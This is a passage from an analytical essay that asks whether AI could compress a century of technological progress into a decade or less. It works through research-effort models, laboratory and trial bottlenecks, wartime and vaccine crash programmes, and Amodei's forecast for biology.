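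Only ten events clearly moved a trend forward by more than a century. The oldest was an Egyptian pyramid of about 2650 BC, and the most recent was a ceramic superconductor in 1987. The first nuclear weapons were also among the ten, because they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

Such jumps are therefore possible but rare. They are probably rarer than ten in 37 trends implies, because the researchers included many trends in which they already suspected a jump. A jump also doesn't always require faster invention. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 made the list for its size, which owed a lot to investors' willingness to pay for a much bigger ship than anyone had built.

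Most technologies improve more steadily, but at very different rates. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted American patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies. Researchers had measured long-term performance for only 30 of them. In those 30, progress was faster where the patents were more central, meaning they lay on more of the citation paths linking other patents. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate rates for the rest.

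They describe performance, Q, with an exponential curve, in which k is the rate of improvement:

Q(t) = Q₀eᵏᵗ

Performance then doubles every 0.693/k years. The table gives some of their estimates, with the doubling times that follow from them.

| Technology | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software for managing networks | 228.8% | 4 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
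| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment | 1.9% | 36 years |

The average improvement was 19% a year, but a few very fast technologies pull it up, and more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. The 20 fastest all involve software. Their estimated rates are also the least certain, because researchers have rarely measured the long-term performance of software, and the method has to extend a pattern found mostly in other technologies.

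The shape of the curve matters more for compression than the exact rates. Singh and colleagues rely on earlier measurements showing that a technology tends to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, with random variation. This growth is exponential, not hyperbolic as in the singularity forecasts, so most individual technologies have apparently not been speeding up in percentage terms. Technology as a whole could still speed up if fast-improving software takes over work from slower technologies. The patents end in 2015, so we can't tell from them whether AI has changed any of these rates since.

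Technologies that receive more research don't clearly improve faster either. The number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of the effort put into it, explains only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates. Pharmaceuticals have more patents than any other technology except semiconductor devices, yet they improve slowly. But comparing different technologies doesn't show what would happen if one of them received ten times as many researchers. Drugs may be hard to improve, and with less research they might have improved even more slowly.

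## How much research effort would fit a century into a decade, a year or a month

A field with ten times as many researchers might advance ten times as fast, or hardly any faster. Economists estimate the effect with a formula that relates the growth of technology to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse used this formula to calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Under the same formula, making that progress in a year or a month would take far more effort.

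### The idea production function

Economists call the formula an idea production function. In the version that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, it is

g = αS^λ A^(−β)

where ^ means "to the power of". The terms are:

- g is the growth rate of technology per year.
- S is research effort.
- A is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity.
- α is a constant that scales the result to match actual growth.
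- λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, twice the effort gives 1.7 times the progress, and a hundred times the effort gives about 32 times.
- β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, an effect called "fishing out". With β at 2.4, once technology has doubled, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the former growth rate.

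Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They found that the effective number of researchers had grown about 20-fold since 1930, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. Even with some duplicated work, 20 times the effort should have made progress about nine times as fast, so each researcher must have been achieving much less. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

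λ is less certain than β, because the data show only that more researchers produced no more growth. Both crowding and harder problems could have contributed to that. When Bloom and colleagues assumed no crowding, they put β at 3.1. Assuming a λ of 0.75 lowered it to 2.4, since crowding then accounted for part of the decline in research productivity.

Technology grows at a steady rate when extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which means that S^λ and A^β rise equally fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers normally grows by 4% a year. S^λ then grows by 0.75 × 4%, or 3% a year, and A^β grows by 2.4 times g. Setting these equal gives the usual rate of progress:

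g = 3% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

Over a century at this rate, technology becomes about 3.5 times as productive while research effort grows about 55-fold. So even the usual rate of progress depends on a growing research workforce. If that workforce's growth slowed to 1% a year, about as fast as the world's population is growing, technology would eventually improve by only 0.3% a year.

### A decade, a year and a month

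MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise by a factor of 600 or more over that decade. In their model, making technology improve ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times today's effort. Effort then has to keep growing by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, because ideas get harder to find. After ten years it would be about 620 times today's level.

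This path puts much of the extra effort at the start. If effort instead rose by the same percentage every year, it would have to grow about 2,700-fold over the decade, because researchers who join in the last few years have little time to contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the necessary growth as about one doubling a year, but by their formula ten doublings give only about 80 years of progress.

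The calculation is simpler if effort jumps to m times today's level and stays there. With today's technology set at 1, the formula gives its level after T years as

A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × m^0.75 × T

A century of progress raises A to 3.49 and A^2.4 to 20.1, so

m^0.75 × T = 636

For ten years, m^0.75 has to be 63.6, which makes m about 254. The table also gives the results for one year and one month, and shows how they change with λ.

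| Value of λ | A century in ten years | In one year | In one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 134 times today's effort | 1,340 times | 16,000 times |
| 0.75 | 254 times | 5,500 times | 150,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1,020 times | 102,000 times | 15 million times |

The value of β makes no difference here. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, a century at the usual rate also contains less progress, and the two effects cancel. The value of λ matters a lot, especially for the shortest period. From the top row to the bottom row, the effort needed to fit a century into ten years rises about eightfold, while the effort needed to fit it into a month rises more than 900-fold.

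λ could be above 0.75 for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who think that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers arises because the ablest people go into research first, so later recruits are less able on average. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so adding more of them should not lower the average. They could still duplicate one another's work, perhaps more than people do, since identical systems may tend to have the same ideas.

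The world has roughly ten million researchers, so only machines could supply the research effort in the middle row. Fitting a century into ten years would take the equivalent of 2.5 billion researchers, nearly a third of everyone alive. Fitting it into one year would take 55 billion, and into a month 1.5 trillion.

Fitting a century of progress into a shorter period also takes more work in total. A century at the usual pace takes about 1,340 years of research at today's level of effort. Making the same progress in ten years takes about 2,500, in one year 5,500, and in one month 12,500. The total rises because so many researchers duplicate one another's work.

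If research effort stayed at 254 times today's level, the first year would produce about 36 years' worth of progress and the tenth only about three, because researchers would have used up the easier ideas by then. Society would feel most of the shock at the beginning.

### Where the effort would come from

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their forecast at the point where AI does as much of the thinking in research as all human researchers together. They expect this point within two decades and think it could come much sooner. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. They calculate that if both trends continued from then on and all the gains went into running more AI researchers, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year.

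In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, electricity shortages have stopped companies from training larger models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Efficiency rises 2.5-fold and computing power doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year and about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would become 50 times as productive, which amounts to more than 300 years of progress. Solving the formula directly gives about 33 times and 280 years, which is still far more than a century.

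In the aggressive case, research effort grows 25-fold every year and is 100 trillion times larger after a decade, but it produces only about 660 years of progress. The extra effort little more than doubles the result because the formula assumes that progress becomes much harder once the easier ideas have been found.

For the same reason, even this case never reaches a century in a month. Each century of progress requires research effort to grow 55-fold, however quickly it happens, so a century every year would take that much growth every year, and a century every month would take it every month. With fivefold annual growth, technology eventually advances by about 40 years each year. With 25-fold annual growth, it advances by about 80 years each year, or 40 years every six months.

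Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case thus fits their forecast of "decades" in "months", but only just, since it compresses about two decades into six months. A century in a month would need a sudden jump in effort far larger than any they project. All these results assume that research needs only thinking.

### Laboratories as well as thinkers

Researchers also need equipment, materials and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by dividing research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

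S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. If P stays fixed, fitting a century of progress into ten years takes about 2,700 times as much thinking as today, instead of 254 times. Fitting it into one year takes about 220,000 times as much, and one month takes about 25 million times.

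Using the same adjustment, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that speeding up progress tenfold takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times, which is 3.7 times the increase. They round their original figure of 600 up to 1,000 and add another factor of ten for safety, which gives a 10,000-fold increase over the decade. Their conservative case supplies a thousand times more than that.

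The safety margin depends, though, on the Cobb–Douglas assumption that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Under this formula, a laboratory with one microscope could make discoveries at any speed if it had enough scientists planning how to use it. In reality, better planning might prevent many wasted experiments, but eventually the microscope would be in use all day on the best experiments anyone could design.

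MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a harsher version, which they credit to Phil Trammell. They suppose that researchers first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide among themselves. As the number of researchers grows, more of the remaining tasks are serial steps, which must wait for the results of earlier ones. Progress then rises with the logarithm of effort, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, which is barely enough to fit a century of progress into a decade even if ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" if ideas do get harder to find.

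If we include that difficulty, with β at 2.4, the decade would produce about 53 years of progress, even if all ten million times the effort were available from the first day. That is still about five times the usual pace. Fitting a century into one year would take about 10^57 times today's effort even without the extra difficulty, which no number of computers could provide.

The economist Charles Jones and several co-authors have studied a still tighter limit, which they call weak links. These are essential tasks that are hard to improve, so they limit progress however well people do everything else. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their analysis, growth can remain modest even when machines take over most tasks, because the few that remain come to account for most of the cost.

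Suppose a research project takes ten months, seven of thinking and three of laboratory work that cannot go any faster. Thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to 3.7 months. Thinking a million times as fast still leaves three months, so the project can never go more than about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up, which would fit a century into a decade, is possible only if the fixed work takes no more than a tenth of the original time. The limit falls to 1% for a century in a year, and to less than 0.1% for a century in a month.

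For each of the four assumptions, the next table shows how many times as fast technology would improve at first, before ideas got harder to find.

| Assumption | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input | 5.6 | 178 | 178,000 |
| Cobb–Douglas, with equipment fixed | 3.3 | 38 | 4,700 |
| Logarithmic returns | 2.7 | 6.2 | 13 |
| Weak link, with 30% of the time fixed | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

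The four assumptions give results that differ by less than a factor of about two when thinking increases tenfold, but by a factor of more than 50,000 when it increases ten-million-fold. We can hardly tell from past evidence which assumption is right, because research effort has grown only about 20-fold since 1930. The forecast therefore depends on extending one of them far beyond the growth seen so far, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's main result uses the most favourable one.

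### Their replies

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical work will slow progress, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not determine the overall rate. Mathematics and other fast-moving fields could advance far enough to produce a century's worth of overall progress even if medicine stood still.

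This reply works well for counting discoveries but less well for productivity, which is what A stands for in the formula, because a sector that becomes very productive often shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming productivity, for example, rose enormously, but people wanted only so much food, and farming now makes up less than 1% of American output. Further gains there add very little to the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that, for this reason, progress in separate sectors does not simply add up. A vast surplus of theorems could have a similarly small effect.

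MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI researchers to make much better use of laboratories, because thinking would be abundant. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative ones and analysing the results. AI researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already replaced experiments on a large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to determine as many structures as AlphaFold did in one. They add that laboratory work still shows finer details that matter for designing drugs.

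AlphaFold is strong evidence that software can remove a particular weak link. But it greatly sped up one step of drug research without shortening drug trials, so the remaining steps now take up a larger share of the time. Thinking can probably replace experiments much more in some fields than in others, and a single average exponent doesn't show that difference.

Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better at research than any person, as well as more numerous. It could train on a subject for the equivalent of a million years, combine knowledge from many fields, and work on a single problem for thousands of lifetimes. The formula counts AI only as additional human researchers, so if they are right, their effort figures are too low. Better research ability would help least where the delay comes from waiting for a patient to recover or a building to go up.

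They may also overestimate how much more equipment is needed, because the amount of equipment would not stay fixed for long. A society that could get so much more out of each laboratory would build more laboratories, and people who lost research jobs to AI, and later robots, could work in them. This seems right over a decade but hardly over a month, because building a laboratory takes longer than that.

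### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to having thinking as its only input, and it sped up dramatically in 2026. OpenAI announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). It was the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Ten more advances followed on 1 August.

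In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

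djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that the event has no precedent in the history of science. A few years earlier, people were mocking the best models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. AI was not just finding easy counterexamples either. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%.

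Research of this kind can therefore speed up enormously within months. But the October results came from problems that other people had already stated precisely, often decades before. Mathematics also involves deciding what to ask and building new theories.

The results have not improved productivity so far either. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications. He expects some to follow once people understand the new ideas or let AI understand and apply them on their behalf. This fits the history of electricity, where Oersted's discovery with a compass needle came about six decades before Edison's lamp. The speed-up in mathematics is therefore good evidence about the most abstract kind of invention but weak evidence about A.

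### AI research on AI

AI research is a harder test. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for patients or building sites, but the experiments still need a lot of computing power. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up this work at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

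According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts. Outsiders therefore cannot check this finding, which matters most for the four assumptions in the table.

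Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much extra research labour a doubling of progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

1. AI models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
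2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. On Cotra's estimate, ten times the labour would only double progress, whereas in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula it would multiply progress by 5.6, or by 3.3 with equipment held fixed. If each further doubling also took a tenfold increase, a tenfold speed-up would need about 2,000 times as much labour. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and it partly reflects the Cobb–Douglas formula used to make it. Still, it suggests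 that thinking has sharply diminishing returns even in a field where every experiment runs on a computer.

Cotra nevertheless concludes from these numbers that, if better models keep speeding up the work that produces the next models, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. That is possible even with poor returns if AI labour grows fast enough to make up for them, as it does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios.

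In November, METR also published direct tests of AI on research tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compares two AI models, it leaves out any speed-up the older one already gave over working without AI. But it was a small pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure.

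*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the working time a skilled person needs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially in the November update, which added much longer tasks. The doubling rate seems solid, as it changed by less than 10% when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method with more allowance for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The lengths themselves were less certain, because errors in those human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

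Those tasks had answers that a computer could check. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research question depends on this kind of judgement, so it could limit progress even in research that needs no laboratory. This limit may not last long, because capabilities are improving so quickly.

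### Saving scientists' time

AI that only saves scientists some time would help far less. If it saved every scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week, and they spent all of that time on research, each could do about 21% more research. With λ at 0.75, that would speed up progress by about 15%. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take an increase in research effort about a hundred times as large at the start, and a larger one every year after that.

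Even the 15% depends on testing keeping up with new hypotheses. If scientists spent the extra hours thinking of hypotheses while their laboratories ran no more experiments than before, untested ideas would pile up and progress would hardly speed up. This is the limit Weitzman described. Laboratories could raise it by buying equipment, hiring technicians or automating experiments, but all of these take time and money.

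## What crash programmes could and could not hurry

In a crash programme, a government tries to get a technology quickly by giving a project priority and more money, staff and equipment than any ordinary laboratory could obtain. The fastest of these programmes are the best evidence of which delays money can remove.

### Four fast programmes

| Programme | Dates | Cost | Science in hand when large-scale funding began | Work done in parallel |
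|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Fission discovered December 1938, first test July 1945 (6.6 years) | $2.2 billion | Fission and the theory of chain reactions | Five ways of making bomb material, with plants going up during the research |
| Penicillin | Discovered 1928, mass-produced by June 1944 (about 16 years) | No single budget; companies paid for much of it | A purified drug that had helped patients | Growing the mould, trying to synthesise the drug, and testing it |
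| Apollo | Approved 1961, moon landing July 1969 (8 years) | $25.8 billion | Long-range rockets and the first human spaceflights | Rocket, spacecraft and lander |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Genetic sequence January 2020, authorisation December 2020 (11 months) | About $20 billion in US contracts | Years of research on mRNA and related viruses | Several vaccines, with manufacture during the trials |

Costs are in the money of the time unless a year is given. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) estimates that the bomb cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives about $309 billion for Apollo in 2025 dollars. The Apollo figure is less certain than it looks because official data support totals of both $25.4 billion and $19.4 billion, as Dreier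 notes in *A new accounting for Apollo*.

Penicillin looks slow here because most of its sixteen years passed before any crash programme began. Alexander Fleming described the mould's effect on bacteria in a 1929 paper that few people noticed, and a decade went by before Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford purified the drug. According to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* (2020), the first patient the Oxford researchers hoped to cure began treatment on 12 February 1941. He soon improved, but the drug was so scarce that they had to recover it from his urine and inject it again, and he died when the supply ran out.

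Florey went to the United States for help that year. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that American firms were making 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942, enough for about 40 patients. In June 1944 they made 117.5 billion, enough for nearly 120,000. The crash programme therefore took about three years and mainly sped up production.

Work on the atomic bomb also began slowly. For almost three years after the discovery of fission, American research was fairly small in scale, and the scientists in charge disagreed about whether a bomb was worth pursuing during the war. President Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, and the first test followed less than four years later.

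Money was a large part of why Apollo moved so fast. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's spending up to its first landing at $290 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's current moon programme, Artemis, began in 2017 and will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028. NASA now has much better computers and materials, and Apollo's experience to draw on, but Artemis will still take about three years longer.

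### How they saved time

In early 1942 nobody knew how to produce enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American wartime research agency, was studying three ways of separating uranium-235 and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. It decided to back all five methods. Two had been dropped by the middle of 1943, and the other three went ahead.

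Suppose there are five possible methods, only one works, and each takes a year and the same amount of money to test. Testing them one after another takes three years on average and five at worst. Testing all five at once takes one year but requires five tests instead of an average of three, so spending two-thirds more cuts the average time by two-thirds.

The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, used the same method. It began on 15 May 2020, according to American Affairs, and supported eight vaccines. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that by spring 2021 Americans were receiving three of them, and two more were in late-stage trials. The previous record for developing a vaccine was four years.

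Backing rival methods can also slow development. OSRD paid little attention to penicillin production at first, partly because its leaders thought chemists would soon be able to synthesise the drug. The chemists failed to do so during the war, but the prospect that they might succeed reportedly made companies reluctant to build plants for growing the mould, since a synthetic drug would have made those plants worthless.

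Building factories before the design was ready saved even more time. When physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Army was already building production plants. An official history quoted by Gross and Sampat calls this overlap a "telescoping of stages". The vaccine makers did much the same in 2020 by producing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They would have had to throw the doses away if the trials had failed.

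Few companies will take that risk without a buyer. Pfizer paid for its own vaccine development, but in July 2020 the American government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. The penicillin makers had less protection. They had to pay for their own early work, and they could not patent the natural molecule because it was already known. OSRD's medical committee spent much of late 1941 persuading them to take part.

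These programmes also suspended ordinary procedures. OSRD's contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing a contract. Penicillin firms got antitrust waivers so they could share results. Congress funded the bomb with almost no idea what it was paying for. Some wartime researchers went much further and tested treatments on prisoners they had deliberately infected, which raised ethical objections even then.

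NASA saved time by testing all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight, in November 1967, instead of proving them one by one. The third Saturn V to fly carried three astronauts around the moon. But haste did harm here too. A fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967 killed three astronauts, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968.

All these methods trade money or safety for time. The first estimate for the bomb was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021), Gross and Sampat argue that such waste is reasonable in an emergency, because spending too little does far more harm than spending too much.

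It would be hard to run a crash programme for every technology. The bomb and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American national output in their most expensive year, so 25 such programmes at once would take about 10%. They would also compete for the same people. MIT's wartime radar laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 staff, and James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, wrote that most advances in pure science stopped during the war. Even if AI systems did the research, the programmes would still compete for factories, materials and test sites.

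### Programmes that missed their aim

People remember the atomic bomb and Apollo programmes because they succeeded. Gross and Sampat say that failed crisis programmes still need research, but several are well known.

In OSRD's search for a malaria drug, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. They found chloroquine, which became a very important treatment after the war but came too late for the troops. The troops used atabrine, a prewar German drug, once researchers had shown that it was safe and General MacArthur had more or less ordered his soldiers to take it. By 1944, malaria cases had fallen sharply.

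President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, at the start of what became known as the war on cancer. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The main problem was that nobody understood the disease well enough to know what to build. Researchers did not identify the first cancer-causing mutation in a human gene until 1982.

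In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration fusion power plant by about 2000, but it never provided most of the money, so the missed date is weak evidence of what full funding could have done. The National Ignition Facility in California is a better test, because the government did build it, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. Its scientists aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers put in, but they didn't succeed until December 2022. Their computer simulations had predicted success much earlier, and the scientists needed years of experiments to find out what the simulations had left out.

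The Congressional Research Service counts $118 billion spent on energy research over 35 years following the oil crisis of 1973, compared with $98 billion for Apollo in the same dollars. But annual spending on energy research peaked at only about 0.1% of national output. Its goals also conflicted, since the new technologies had to be clean, varied and commercially viable. Unlike Apollo, they also had to compete with existing products on price. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was meant to support large plants for making oil substitutes, closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

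Crash programmes have therefore done best when scientists already understood the basic problem, success was easy to recognise and the government was the main customer. Their leaders also chose projects that looked likely to finish soon. Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, put the bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready during the war. The same money would thus speed up an average technology less than the famous cases suggest.

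### Steps that have to wait

Money was hardly a constraint on the Covid-19 vaccines, but testing and production still took Moderna eleven months. The company had settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so faster design could have saved only a few days. In Pfizer's main trial, about 43,000 volunteers received two injections three weeks apart. The researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data on half of the volunteers.

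Such delays are serial steps, which extra people or machines cannot shorten. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described their effect in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a program could run on many processors. His formula, now called Amdahl's law, also gives the weak-link limit on research. If f is the fraction of the original time that nobody can shorten, and everything else goes s times as fast, then

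speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/f.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and four of those years are unavoidable waiting, for example to see whether patients stay healthy. Then f is 0.4, so the programme can go at most 2.5 times as fast. The next table shows what happens if researchers also find ways to reduce the waiting.

| Waiting that remains | Total if the other six years' work goes ten times as fast | Total if it takes no time at all |
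|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4.6 years (2.2 times as fast) | 4 years (2.5 times) |
| 2 years | 2.6 years (3.8 times) | 2 years (5 times) |
| 1 year | 1.6 years (6.3 times) | 1 year (10 times) |

Once the other work goes ten times as fast, making it instantaneous saves only about seven more months, while cutting the waiting from four years to two saves two years.

Amdahl's law limits how much a single programme can be sped up, but the waiting periods for a hundred drugs can run at the same time. If researchers start twenty times as many programmes, twenty times as many drugs will finish each year after the first few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore accept that more AI research may take a few years to speed up progress, but they think this lag would delay the fast decade rather than prevent it.

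The waits do add up when each drug depends on what researchers learned from the last one. At ten years per programme, ten generations of drugs take a century. At four years each, they would still take 40 years. Each programme would have to take one year to fit all ten into a decade, and about five weeks to fit them into a single year. How far medicine can be compressed therefore depends on how many generations it needs and how long each one takes.

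### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's forecast for biology takes these delays seriously. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists five things that limit what greater intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
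- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than present computers can.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For example, it might develop tests on cells that replace slow experiments on animals.

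His forecast is for 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory work. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a few talented people make most of them and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

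Penicillin supports this argument, since Fleming's discovery sat largely unused for a decade. But CRISPR and penicillin are easy to pick out in hindsight. In 1990 a biologist could have named thousands of curious facts about bacteria, and most of them have led to nothing useful. AI could examine them all much faster than people can, but laboratories would still have to test the promising ones.

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could fit a century of biology into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He expects a new drug to take about a year from start to finish and to need only a few attempts. That is close to the one year per programme needed to fit ten generations into a decade, so his forecast is at least consistent with his account of the delays.

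It is harder to say whether a year is realistic. Amodei points to the Covid-19 vaccines and argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. He is partly right, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients in its trial. But the vaccine trials were also quick because so many people were catching Covid-19 in 2020. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that disability, organ failure and death from chronic diseases take years to appear, however good the drug is. The wait is longest for ageing.

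Trials can sometimes use a substitute measure. Trials of HIV drugs, for example, measure the amount of virus in the blood, which changes within weeks, so researchers don't have to wait to compare death rates. Amodei hopes for similar measures of ageing. Finding one takes time, though, because researchers have to show that it predicts how long people live, which requires following people for years or using old records.

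Others think he is too cautious. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them. That is a fair point about the distant future, but a forecast of five to ten years also depends on how soon someone finds a way around them.

Amodei has not withdrawn the forecast. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the forecast inspired Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life sciences partnerships. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. He has also become more openly worried about the consequences, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he doubts whether social and political systems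 are mature enough for such power.

None of this tests the prediction about biology, whose timeline starts when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026. AI now meets one of his criteria, proving unsolved theorems, but it is not yet directing most biological research.

### Reducing the wait

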